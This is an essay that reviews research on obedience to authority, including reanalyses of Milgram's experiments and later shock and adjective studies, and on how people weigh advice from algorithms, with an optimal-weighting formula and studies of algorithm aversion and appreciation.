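But only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth. Suppose that half of hesitant participants will give in to any prod and the other half to none. The first prod would then succeed half the time and every later prod would fail, even if all four had identical wording. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the experimenter broke a promise with the fourth prod, since he told participants they had no choice after assuring them that they could withdraw. They also argue that a polite request from someone in charge can work as a command. An employee whose boss asks "Could you send me that today?" knows that they are expected to do it.

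Haslam, Reicher and Birney gave each participant only one of the four prods, to separate the effect of its wording from that of its place in the sequence. The 100 participants took part online and thought they were in a neuroscience study of how people link words and images. They saw 30 photographs of groups and had to choose one of five insulting adjectives, such as "lazy" or "cruel", for each. The photographs started with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family out walking, so the choice was easy at first and unpleasant by the end. After every choice, the participant's prod appeared above two buttons, one to continue and one to stop.

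Beforehand, 25 other people had classified the prods. Three-quarters of them called the fourth prod an order. The second prod, "The experiment requires that you continue", was the one they most often classed as a reference to the needs of science.

| Prod (25 people each) | Average picture reached | Reached the last picture | Answered the final questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 21.7 | 24% | 68% |
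| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 26.9 | 64% | 88% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 23.0 | 56% | 64% |
| "You have no other choice, you must continue" | 19.5 | 44% | 52% |

The appeal to the experiment did best on all three measures, and people who received it went significantly further than those who received the order. In a University of Queensland (2014) article about the work, Haslam said that people make "active choices on the basis of appeals to objectives" they value.

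However, the table does not show that orders backfire. Eleven people reached the last picture after the order, compared with six after the polite request. Sixteen reached it after the appeal to the experiment, which is not reliably more than after the order. Across all four groups, how much a prod resembled an order was almost unrelated to finishing the pictures (a correlation of 0.05).

The experiment also cannot show that a shared cause moved people to continue. How often raters saw a prod as an appeal to science was perfectly correlated with how often they saw it as giving a justification. Perhaps people who dislike a task want a reason to continue, and any decent reason would do. Haslam, Reicher and Birney reply that the justification worked because it referred to a cause participants shared. Testing that would require a prod that gives an equally good reason unrelated to science, such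 as "We can only pay the research assistant if you continue".

The participants who answered the final questions identified only weakly with the researchers (3.0 on a seven-point scale) but fairly strongly with the aims of the study (5.0) and with psychological science (5.4). The theory's supporters take this to mean that people follow a leader as the representative of a cause, whether or not they feel a personal bond with him.

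### Neuroscience, social science and actors

If people continue for the sake of science, they should go further when a project seems more scientific. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested this in four studies that used the same photographs and adjectives. In the first three, they told some participants that the research advanced neuroscience and others that it advanced social science, which people tend to see as less typical of science.

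In the first study, with 198 postgraduate students, the neuroscience group completed an average of 22.8 pictures, compared with 18.1 for the social science group. This clear difference is the best experimental evidence for the theory.

The second study recruited 520 people online. Many had not understood the task, so the first author read the participants' comments, without knowing which group they were in, and kept only the 396 who had clearly understood it. Among these, the neuroscience group again went further, with 27.5 pictures against 25.8, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. When the researchers included all 520 people, the difference disappeared.

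The third study, with 382 participants, found no difference. Birney and colleagues collected the data in December 2020, when governments were relying on behavioural science to slow COVID-19, and they suggest that social science then seemed as important as neuroscience. Participants did rate the two as equally important. But they still rated neuroscience as the "harder" science, by about as much as in the earlier studies, where the researchers had used that rating to check that their framing had worked.

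If the COVID explanation was right, people who thought the study more scientific should have gone further, even without a difference between the two fields. The fourth study asked its 306 participants how scientific they found it, and their answers had almost no correlation (0.01) with how many pictures they completed.

Birney and colleagues nevertheless count the fourth study as support because of indirect links. For example, people who found the study more scientific were happier to have taken part, and happier people had completed more pictures. Such an indirect link can exist even if finding the study scientific is unrelated overall to the number of pictures completed, because another effect may offset it. But participants answered these questions after they had finished or quit. Someone who had just described 30 groups in insulting terms had a motive to feel that it had been worthwhile,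 so completing more pictures could have led to the favourable answers, rather than the reverse.

Choosing a rude word for a photograph also hurts nobody, and no learner asks the participant to stop. *Shock Treatment* restored that conflict with 14 professional actors. Each developed a character with a film director and then took part, as that character, in a psychology experiment. The director had told them almost nothing about the experiment, which reconstructed Milgram's laboratory with a fake shock machine, a learner and an experimenter.

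All 14 participants went to at least 195 volts, and the average maximum was 301. Ten of them heard the fourth prod, and nine of those stopped at once. Afterwards they rated how much their character had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Those who identified more with the experimenter relative to the learner tended to give a higher maximum shock, with a correlation of 0.56. Most of this effect came from identification with the learner, which had a correlation of −0.59 with the highest shock. The correlation for identification with the experimenter was 0.36, which could easily be due to chance in so small a group. The study best supports the claim that people who feel close to a victim stop sooner. This finding is important, but it is compatible with most theories of obedience.

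### Experiments in which someone seems to get hurt

Several later experiments put more pressure on the theory, because participants gave shocks and the researchers either varied the cause or measured identification.

In *Participant concerns for the Learner*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) manipulated how much participants in their virtual-reality version identified with the science. High identifiers were less stressed, as one might expect if they believed in what they were doing, but they also gave the learner more help and were more hesitant to press the shock button. The researchers thought the results refuted the agentic state. The hesitation is also hard to reconcile with any simple version of engaged followership, in which believers in the science should press more readily.

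*Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) reports the Polish experiment in which participants obeyed as much when the stated purpose was market research as when it was science. Whether the study took place at a university also made no significant difference. Supporters of the identification account could reply that people may identify with market research too, but if people can identify with any stated purpose, the theory no longer predicts when they will refuse.

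Le and Caspar's experiment, published in May 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether people who identify more with an experimenter obey her more. Seventy people came to a laboratory in Ghent in pairs and took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could give the victim real, mildly painful shocks, whose strength the researchers had set for each person beforehand. The agent sat in another room and watched the victim's hand on a screen. In each of 96 rounds, the agent heard the experimenter's recorded voice say "Give a shock" (64 times) or "Don't give a shock" (32 times) and then pressed one of two keys. Nobody prodded those who refused, and the researchers had told everyone they could stop at any time.

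On average, participants refused an order to shock in 22.4% of all rounds, or about a third of the rounds with such an order, though some never refused.

After playing both roles, participants filled in a 14-item questionnaire about their identification with the experimenter, with statements such as "I feel strong ties with this experimenter". Le and Caspar split the participants at the median into low- and high-identification groups. The groups did not differ in how often they refused (p = 0.78), and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about five to one. They also did not differ in how responsible they felt or how painful they thought the shocks were.

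Identification did seem to affect the sense of agency, which Le and Caspar measured by temporal binding. People who identified little with the experimenter had a stronger sense of agency when they defied an order to shock than when they obeyed one, but those who identified strongly with her showed no such difference. Le and Caspar suggest that defiance restored a feeling of control to people with no bond to the experimenter, while those who had a bond felt more conflicted about defying her.

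This finding is less secure than the one about refusals. It appeared when the researchers scaled each person's time estimates to that person's own average and spread, but not when they used the raw errors in milliseconds. It also gives little support to either theory. High identifiers should have felt more strongly that the shocks they gave under orders were their own doing if they had adopted the experimenter's aims, and less strongly if they had passed responsibility to her. The two groups' scores for obeyed shocks were almost identical.

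### A median split and a measured bond

Le and Caspar's result on refusals counts against engaged followership, but how heavily depends on how they measured identification and formed the groups.

A median split throws away information. The median here was 5.1 on a seven-point scale, so someone who scored 5.2 was grouped with people who scored 7.0 rather than people who scored 5.0. When scores follow a bell curve, splitting at the median weakens a correlation by about a fifth. That alone would not hide a strong effect, and identification also did not predict refusals in a model that included several other measures.

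The range of scores is a bigger concern. The "low" group averaged 4.5, which is above the middle of the scale, and nobody in the study scored below 3.1. The experiment therefore compared people who identified moderately with the experimenter to those who identified strongly. It provides little evidence about people who think the experimenter is a fraud. Le and Caspar also chose the sample size to detect a large difference, and with about 35 people in each group they could easily have missed a modest one.

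Le and Caspar measured identification instead of manipulating it, so any difference in obedience between the two groups could have been due to another trait, such as agreeableness. Obeying could also have increased identification, since a person who has just given 60 shocks may prefer to think well of whoever asked for them. Both of these would tend to create a link between identification and obedience. Le and Caspar found no link, so neither explains their result.

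A better reply from supporters of engaged followership is that the questionnaire measured ties to the experimenter, while their theory concerns the cause she represents. Participants knew only that they were in a study of social decision-making, so they had no noble purpose to follow. This is a fair point, and it fits the low identification with researchers in the adjective study. But the theory's supporters should then say in advance which kind of identification counts, because studies on both sides have used ratings of the experimenter.

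Le and Caspar's other results slightly favor the obedience account. People who felt more responsible refused more often, and people who considered respect for authority morally important refused less often. Both findings came from exploratory analyses, and the researchers asked about responsibility only once, at the end.

### Separating shared aims from obedience

Researchers can tell the two accounts apart by testing whether an appeal to a shared goal succeeds where an order fails. So far it sometimes does, but the results are hard to interpret because Milgram's phrases mix appeals with orders. On a seven-point scale, raters gave "The experiment requires that you continue" 5.5 as a reference to science and 4.1 as an order.

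A cleaner experiment would vary the speaker's rank and the cause they appeal to independently. A request should work better when it comes from the person in charge, whatever the cause, if the obedience account is right, and when it serves a cause the listener already supports, even if the speaker has no rank, if the identification account is right. Every participant would need the same freedom to leave, so that the order did not also break a promise that they could.

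The two accounts also differ about what people do when nobody is checking. Someone who merely obeys does only what he is told, while someone who believes in the aim does extra work, fills in gaps in his instructions and carries on after the boss has left. Haslam and Reicher point out that Milgram's participants had little chance to show such initiative, since all they could do was press a switch.

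When Milgram's participants showed initiative, they mostly worked against the study's stated aim. Several in the telephone condition secretly gave weaker shocks, and some participants stressed the right answer. Either would have ruined a real study of punishment and learning, and someone who was hurting a stranger for the sake of science would be unlikely to falsify the data. Other participants may well have believed in the study's aim, since people who went to 450 volts could have had different reasons.

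### Machines that seem to serve a good cause

The identification account predicts that people will defer more to a machine when it seems to serve a cause they share. Suppose a benefits office introduces a program that flags claims as possible fraud. The office tells some caseworkers that the program protects money for families in need, and tells others that it cuts administrative costs. If the account is right, caseworkers who care about those families will follow the program more in the first group, even if everyone knows that it is equally accurate in both. They will also do more than follow it, for instance by looking for suspicious claims that it missed. But they will defer less once they have met the claimant, because they will then have a tie to that person.

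The account also predicts that the wording on the screen matters. A caseworker might resist if told "You must accept this recommendation" but go along with "Stopping this payment protects families who need help". None of the experiments above involved advice from a machine, but in the adjective studies the prods were only text on a web page, with no experimenter in the room. Participants presumably took the prods as coming from the researchers, and a caseworker might likewise take the program's advice as coming from her agency. She could then identify with the agency's purpose without feeling close to the program.

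A test of the identification account would have to rule out the possibility that people who think a system shares their aims also assume it is more often right, and follow it for that reason. Researchers would need to show all participants the same accuracy record for the system and vary only its stated purpose.

If the prediction is correct, a good cause could make people easier to lead into doing harm. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2016), in *Questioning authority*, argue that people who commit atrocities do so out of commitment to a cause they believe is noble. On a much smaller scale, a caseworker who doubts a fraud flag may still stop the payment because she accepts that protecting other families will involve occasional mistakes. Her wish to protect those families makes her more willing to act even when the flag is wrong, but no better at spotting errors. She may also feel no need to blame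 the program afterwards, since she thinks she did the right thing.

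## What the recordings of Milgram's sessions show about trust, disbelief and pressure

Milgram taped his sessions, and an archive at Yale holds the recordings, participants' questionnaires and some analyses he never published. Researchers who have studied this material since about 2010 have come to doubt both earlier accounts. They put less weight on what participants thought of authority or science and more on what happened between the people in the room. Some think participants continued because they trusted the experimenter to keep the learner safe, or suspected that the shocks were fake. Others think the experimenter's manner left participants no easy point at which to stop.

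### What participants said minutes afterwards

When a session ended, the experimenter interviewed the participant and often asked directly why they had continued or stopped. In *Normalizing trust* (2017), Hollander and Turowetz analysed these conversations using ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations. Turowetz and Hollander's *Explaining Milgram* describes the material as 117 interviews from five of Milgram's conditions, including one with women and one in which the learner was a friend or relative. In 91 interviews, the participant gave at least one reason for their actions. Of these participants, 46 had gone to the end and 45 had refused.

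Of the 46 who had gone to the end, 72% said the learner was not really being harmed, 59% said they were following instructions, and 24% mentioned the importance of the experiment. A few said they felt bound by an agreement they had made. Many gave more than one reason. One participant told the experimenter that if things had been that serious, "you woulda stopped me".

Hollander and Turowetz think this man reacted as people usually do when something odd happens in a respectable place. He had assumed from the start that he was in an ordinary study run by competent people. When the learner screamed and the experimenter took no notice, one way to keep that assumption was to conclude that the screams didn't mean what they seemed to mean. On this view, he took the experimenter's calm as evidence that the learner was safe.

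In *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher (2018) defended their theory of engaged followership with two arguments. The first was that the interviews put people on the defensive. When one participant started to explain when he would have stopped, the experimenter replied that he hadn't stopped. Someone challenged like this is likely to say that nobody got hurt, and has little reason to praise science. The second argument was that trusting the experimenter is itself a sign of identifying with him, since participants believed his assurances because they accepted his standing as a scientist.

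The first argument is good, but it applies at least as much to their own evidence. The Psychologist points out that participants' grateful comments about science come from a survey Milgram mailed them weeks or months after the sessions, when they already knew the study's purpose.

The second argument defines identification too broadly. Airline passengers trust the pilot without feeling any bond with him or caring about the airline's goals. If trust in someone's competence counts as identification, almost any case of compliance would support the theory. According to Turowetz and Hollander, the participants who said the learner was safe gave no sign of approving of how the experimenter ran the study or of sharing his aims.

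In their reply, *Multiple compliant processes* (2018), Hollander and Turowetz accept that engaged followership fits some participants, such as one who said he "liked the idea of the experiment". They don't claim that trust explains every participant's behavior, and they think Milgram's design was too loose to show which explanation matters most.

The bigger weakness of the interviews is that the reasons people give after hurting a stranger may be excuses. The 72% figure also covers only people who went to the end. If those who refused had trusted the experimenter just as much, trust could not explain why some stopped and others didn't. Comparing the two groups requires a question that everyone answered, and Milgram's questionnaire had one, though on a slightly different matter.

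### Whether participants believed in the shocks

A participant could think the shocks were painful but safe, since the experimenter had said they would cause no permanent damage. Or he could suspect that the learner was an actor who received no shocks. These two beliefs are easy to confuse, but only the second would mean that Milgram failed to create the situation he wanted to study.

The historian Gina Perry found in the archive an analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, of how participants' belief in the shocks related to their behaviour. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 18 of 23 conditions, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a hundred times.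 *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) describes their further analysis of 656 questionnaires. Overall, 56% of participants had defied the experimenter, and believers were two and a half times as likely to do so. Perry concluded that obedience was not automatic and that participants were making "commonsense judgements" about what was happening.

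In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reject what they call the incredulity hypothesis, the idea that participants saw through the deception. They give their reasons in a Scientific American article, *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. Participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and those who obeyed reported about as much belief as those who didn't. Participants' distress would also be hard to understand if they had known the shocks were fake. Finally, the researchers count 20 replications around the world, some with quite different set-ups. In one, participants followed orders to make discouraging remarks to a job applicant until he failed a test he needed to pass to get the job.

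Oddly, the two groups disagree about what Milgram's own participants reported. The breakdown of the answers in Milgram's 1974 book helps explain why.

| What participants said they had thought | Defied the experimenter | Went to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| Had doubts, but thought he probably was | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| Not sure | 6.0% | 6.2% |
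| Thought he probably or certainly was not | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The first two rows add up to 85% of those who defied and 74% of those who obeyed, so Doris and colleagues are right that most people in both groups more or less believed in the shocks. But those who obeyed were less likely to be fully convinced, and more than twice as likely to think the shocks were fake, as Perry and colleagues would expect.

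Based on the table and the overall defiance rate of 56%, roughly 38% of those who fully believed went to the end, compared with 52% of everyone else. This difference is smaller than "two and a half times", but that figure is presumably a ratio of odds and would depend on how the researchers grouped the answers. Doubt seems to have raised the obedience rate somewhat, but more than a third of those with no doubts still went to 450 volts.

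Even this may overstate the effect of doubt, because Milgram asked the question after revealing the deception. By then, participants who had gone to the end had a motive to remember being suspicious, and those who had refused had a motive to remember being sure the shocks were real. The answers also can't test Hollander and Turowetz's idea directly, because someone who ticked "fully believed" that the shocks hurt could still have trusted the experimenter to prevent serious injury.

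### Obedient participants who broke the rules

The recordings avoid some of these problems because they capture what people did at the time. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy used them to check whether obedient participants carried out the experiment as instructed, which most researchers had taken for granted. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, describes the method and results of their *Political Psychology* article, *From legitimate to illegitimate violence*.

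Kaposi and Sumeghy took 136 complete recordings from four conditions similar to the baseline. For each shock, the participant was supposed to do five things:

1. Read out the test question.
2. Say whether the learner's answer was right.
3. Announce the voltage.
4. Press the switch.
5. Read out the correct answer.

The researchers counted a violation whenever the participant left out a step or did it in a way that defeated its purpose. The most common violation among obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was still screaming. He could not have heard it, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock.

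No obedient participant followed the procedure throughout. They always pressed the switch, but on average 48.4% of their shock sequences contained at least one violation. Among participants who later quit, the average was 30.6% of the sequences they completed before refusing, and several committed no violations in those sequences. Violations were rare early in the session, rose sharply as the learner's protests grew, and stayed high after he fell silent.

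These results fit poorly with Milgram's explanation. If obedient participants were in the agentic state, they should have been the most careful to do the job well, but they often neglected their other instructions and reliably followed only the one to shock the learner. The results also fit poorly with engaged followership, because reading questions over the learner's screams made the memory test worthless as science.

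The comparison between the two groups is less convincing than it looks, because violations were more common late in the session and only people who kept going reached the late stages. Suppose that everyone broke the rules in 20% of the first ten sequences and in 60% of the rest. Someone who completed all 30 would average 47%, while someone who quit after 15 would average 33%. That gap would be nearly as large as the one Kaposi and Sumeghy found, even though the two people had behaved identically while both were taking part. People who quit early also had fewer chances to make a mistake, so a perfect record was easier for them. To show that obedient participants were more careless, researchers need to compare the two groups at the same voltages.

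This problem doesn't affect the finding that matters most for the two theories, which is that obedient participants broke the rules in nearly half of their sequences. Milgram might have explained this by calling reading over the screams a way of relieving strain, like looking away. Haslam and Reicher might say that participants concluded the skipped steps didn't matter to the science because the experimenter rarely corrected them. Both replies are reasonable, but each makes its theory harder to test, because careful and careless work would then both support it.

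Petrova notes that the tapes can't show why people broke the rules. A man who reads a question over the learner's screams may be trying not to hear them, or hurrying to finish the session. He may be too upset to remember the procedure. Or he may have decided that the learner is acting, and so has no reason to bother with the memory test. All of these would sound much the same on tape.

### The experimenter's silence and "Please continue"

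Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence worked as a form of coercion, leaving participants less free to choose than "willing obedience" implies. He let the memory test break down without comment, so the stated rules no longer seemed to apply, yet he clearly still expected participants to give the shocks.

In the earlier *Please continue*, Kaposi (2021) tried to account for everything the experimenter did in 140 sessions. He found almost no attempts to inspire or bully participants. The experimenter used the mildest prod, "Please continue", nearly three times as often as the other three combined, and participants almost always went on. When the experimenter argued with them instead, they tended to leave at once.

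Kaposi gives an example from a session with a woman known as Participant 2010. The learner had been screaming but was silent when she gave him 405 volts. She read the next question, got no answer, and asked the experimenter whether he thought the man was all right. He replied, "Please continue". After a pause she announced 420 volts and pressed the switch.

In Kaposi's view, the phrase was effective because it ignored her question. She had given the experimenter a chance to discuss the learner's condition, and he answered as if she had only lost her place. In a description of his wider project, *Milgram and Beyond*, Kaposi attributes the experimenter's power to this kind of disengagement from participants' moral concerns rather than to explicit instructions. But Hollander and Turowetz could also explain the exchange by trust. She had asked someone who ought to know whether the learner was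 all right, and the experimenter's lack of concern may have suggested that he was.

The success of "Please continue" is also weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason as the failure of the fourth prod. The experimenter used it first, often with people who had barely hesitated. He would have been more likely to argue with people who were already arguing with him, and many of them might have left whatever he said. Kaposi describes the phrase as part of a relentless assault on the participants, but a count of who continued after hearing it is weak support for such a strong claim.

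A more modest version assumes only that people ordinarily find it hard to stop. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists several older explanations of this kind. People expect others to dislike them if they openly defy someone in charge. Participants were also caught by surprise, because they had come to have their own memories tested, and people tend to continue what they have started. To stop, a participant had to interrupt a routine and contradict a polite man who gave him nothing to argue against, with no signal that it was time to do so.

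### Machines that someone else has made safe

If this reading of Milgram applies to machines, people will go along with a system more readily when they assume that someone else has made it safe. They will also do so more readily when they have no clear opportunity to stop.

Suppose a hospital program recommends that a nurse give a dose that looks too high to her. She may reason that the developer tested the program, that the hospital approved it, and that the pump would refuse a truly dangerous dose. This is very close to telling Milgram's experimenter that he would have stopped the session if something were seriously wrong. Her assumption is often sensible, because hospitals do have such checks. But it fails when the check doesn't exist, or when the person responsible for it is relying on the nurse to catch the error.

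The first prediction resembles that of the obedience account, but an experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could hold the program's accuracy constant, tell some nurses that the hospital will take the blame for any error, and tell others that a pharmacist will check every dose before the patient receives it. The hospital's promise should increase deference more if people are handing over responsibility, and the pharmacist's check should increase it more if they are trusting someone to prevent harm.

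The second prediction is about task design. If the nurse's screen offers only a button marked "Next", she has to break the routine to object, as Milgram's participants did. If she types in a question about the dose and the program only repeats its recommendation, she is in much the same position as Participant 2010. The program might also let her skip a required step without comment, as the experimenter did, for example by accepting a form with the patient's weight left blank. She could then learn that she may skip the safety steps but must still give the dose.

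Giving people a chance to stop probably isn't enough by itself. Participants in Haslam, Reicher and Birney's adjective experiment saw a stop button after every choice, and 47 of the 100 still went on to the last picture. Nobody was screaming at them to quit, so they had less reason to press it than Milgram's participants would have had. Similarly, a nurse who sees nothing wrong with a dose won't press a stop button.

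## The accuracy account, in which people follow whoever they think is right more often

According to the accuracy account, people deciding whether to defer to a machine usually estimate roughly how often it is right and how often they would be right alone, then lean toward whichever seems better. Similarly, people check the weather forecast before packing a suitcase because forecasters know more about tomorrow's weather than they do. They rarely feel that forecasters have authority over them or share a cause with them.

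If this account is correct, following a machine is often sensible, and people can defer too little as well as too much. To tell whether someone deferred too much or too little, researchers need to know how much weight the advice should have received. For numerical estimates, they can calculate that weight with some algebra.

### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose a city manager and a program each forecast how many applications a grant will attract. Neither guesses too high or too low on average, but both make errors. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of her errors, which measures their typical size, and σ₂ that of the program's errors. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are independent and close to 1 if she and the program tend to make the same mistakes. If she moves a share w of the way from her forecast to the program's, then

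final error = (1 − w) × her error + w × the program's error

The average squared size of the final error is its variance, V:

V = (1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Plotted against w, V is a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for w gives

best weight = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With independent errors, the terms containing ρ disappear:

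best weight = own variance / (own variance + adviser's variance)

If her errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the program's have one of 10, the variances are 400 and 100, and the best weight on the program's forecast is 400/500, or 0.8, assuming the errors are uncorrelated. If they correlate at 0.5, the longer formula gives a weight of (400 − 100)/(500 − 200), or 1, so she should adopt the program's forecast and ignore her own.

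| Weight she gives the program | Typical error if errors are independent | Typical error if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When the errors are independent, she should still give her own forecast some weight, even though it is only half as accurate, because her mistakes sometimes cancel the program's. They cancel less when the errors are correlated, and she does best to defer completely once the correlation reaches the program's standard deviation divided by her own, which here is 10/20. (Above that point the formula gives a weight greater than 1, meaning that she should move past the advice.) In both columns, ignoring the program at least doubles her typical error.

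At any correlation below 1, the formula also implies that someone should move exactly halfway toward an adviser who is as accurate as she is, and more than halfway toward one who is more accurate. This makes the accuracy account testable. It requires only that people act on their beliefs about accuracy, even if those beliefs are wrong. If people think a program is more accurate than they are and still move less than halfway toward its advice, something else is holding them back.

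### Whether a machine's word can replace one's own reasons

Philosophers have debated a similar question about belief. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) recounts how Linda Zagzebski adapted an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz to propose that an authority's testimony should replace the evidence a person already has. On this view, a patient who learns her doctor's diagnosis should drop her own hunch rather than average the two.

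In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks some AI systems may count as epistemic authorities because they are much better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. The "track-record" argument for replacing your own reasons with their output is that if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own reasons can only make the result less accurate.

The table shows that this argument holds when errors are correlated at 0.5, because any mixing makes the forecast worse, but fails when errors are independent, because a weight of 0.8 beats full deference. The argument therefore depends on whether the person knows anything that the machine has not already taken into account. For example, a nurse who knows that a patient stopped taking a drug yesterday may have information that a dosing program lacks.

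But the argument is easier to defend as practical advice, because people rarely know the right weight. In the example with independent errors, the city manager beats full deference if she gives the program a weight between 0.6 and 1. If she gives it less than 0.6, she would do better to adopt its forecast outright. In advice experiments, people typically move only about a third of the way toward the advice, so many of them could do better by simply accepting a more accurate adviser's answer.

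Lange rejects the rule for other reasons. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. They also get few of the warning signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that might make them doubt a human expert. A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained output has no reasons left to build on. This last objection applies more to a program that returns only a label than to a chatbot that can explain its answer on request, although the explanation may not be how the chatbot reached that answer.

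He proposes instead that an AI's output should count as one strong reason among others. Users should defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

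When none of these applies, the user defers, so in routine cases the proposal is much like replacing one's own reasons. Its advantage is in exceptional cases. Lange argues that watching for these maintains experts' skills, but it also depends on those skills, since a doctor who can no longer read a scan will struggle to notice that one is unusual. He thinks few current systems meet the conditions for deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

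Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities*, deny that an AI system can have genuine expertise or that high accuracy obliges people to rely on it. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary by the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics, they allow AI only a weak authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar critic that a system need not be an expert to be a source of authority and trust. They also argue that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

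The dispute matters more for what people owe to accurate machines than for why they follow them. People believe a thermometer over the feeling of their own forehead without thinking it is an expert.

### Forecasters who saw a model make mistakes

Accuracy alone does not explain whose advice people follow, because professionals have long resisted statistical formulas that outperform human judges. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and showed that formulas beat human judges in fields such as academic performance and parole. A later analysis of 136 studies found that the formulas had an average advantage of 10%. But experts were sceptical of Meehl's findings, and for decades researchers explained this reluctance mostly with anecdotes.

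In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to the tendency to give an algorithm less weight than a human adviser of equal or lower accuracy. They also tested one possible cause: they suspected that people lose faith in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, even if humans make bigger ones.

In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They predicted each past applicant's percentile rank among classmates from eight facts, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. One group first practised on 15 applicants and learned the true results. Another group saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants, a third saw both their own and the model's, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten new applicants,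 at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose the model, even when they had also seen the human's predictions. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who could compare the two had seen the model beat the human. Even among those people, the drop in choosing the model was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

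Participants' confidence ratings changed in a similar way. The table shows the averages from the first study, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model, but seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

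This reaction was partly reasonable. In the group that saw both, the model missed by an average of 23 percentiles. Guessing 50 every time would miss by about 25 if the applicants were spread evenly from 0 to 100. Participants had heard that "thoughtful analysts" built the model, so they may well have expected better. But their own forecasts missed by nearly 27, so they had more reason to doubt themselves than the model.

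People had less excuse for rejecting the model in two further studies, which asked them to rank US states by number of airline passengers. The model's average error was about four places, compared with more than eight for the participants. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. The effect was not only vanity about their own forecasts, because it also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

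One result from the business school task fits the accuracy account well. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which made the task easier, and they chose the model less often than other participants did. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves. They apparently compared the model's accuracy with their own, as the account predicts, but overestimated their own.

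### The same advice with two labels

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. They gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were advised that the answer might be 163 pounds, and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was one pound off. Participants read one of two true descriptions of it. Half read that it was the average estimate of other participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from participants' estimates.

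| What participants estimated | Weight when labelled as human | Weight when labelled as an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's position in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues found that people give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. They call this algorithm appreciation. The 119 researchers who predicted the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite, with human advice getting more weight by an average of 0.14.

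The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, the people who hadn't seen the model perform preferred it or were indifferent. Many later writers nevertheless cited the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, without showing them any record of past accuracy. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent aversion to machines is therefore a preference for one's own opinion.

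Expertise made people less willing to take advice of any kind. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who forecast more often at work. Both groups estimated the man's weight and gave probabilities for three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave advice more weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave advice little weight whatever its label.

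The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the professionals were less accurate with algorithmic advice because they made so little use of it. Under the formula, a real expert can discount advice because her own variance is lower, but the professionals' results suggest that they overestimated this advantage.

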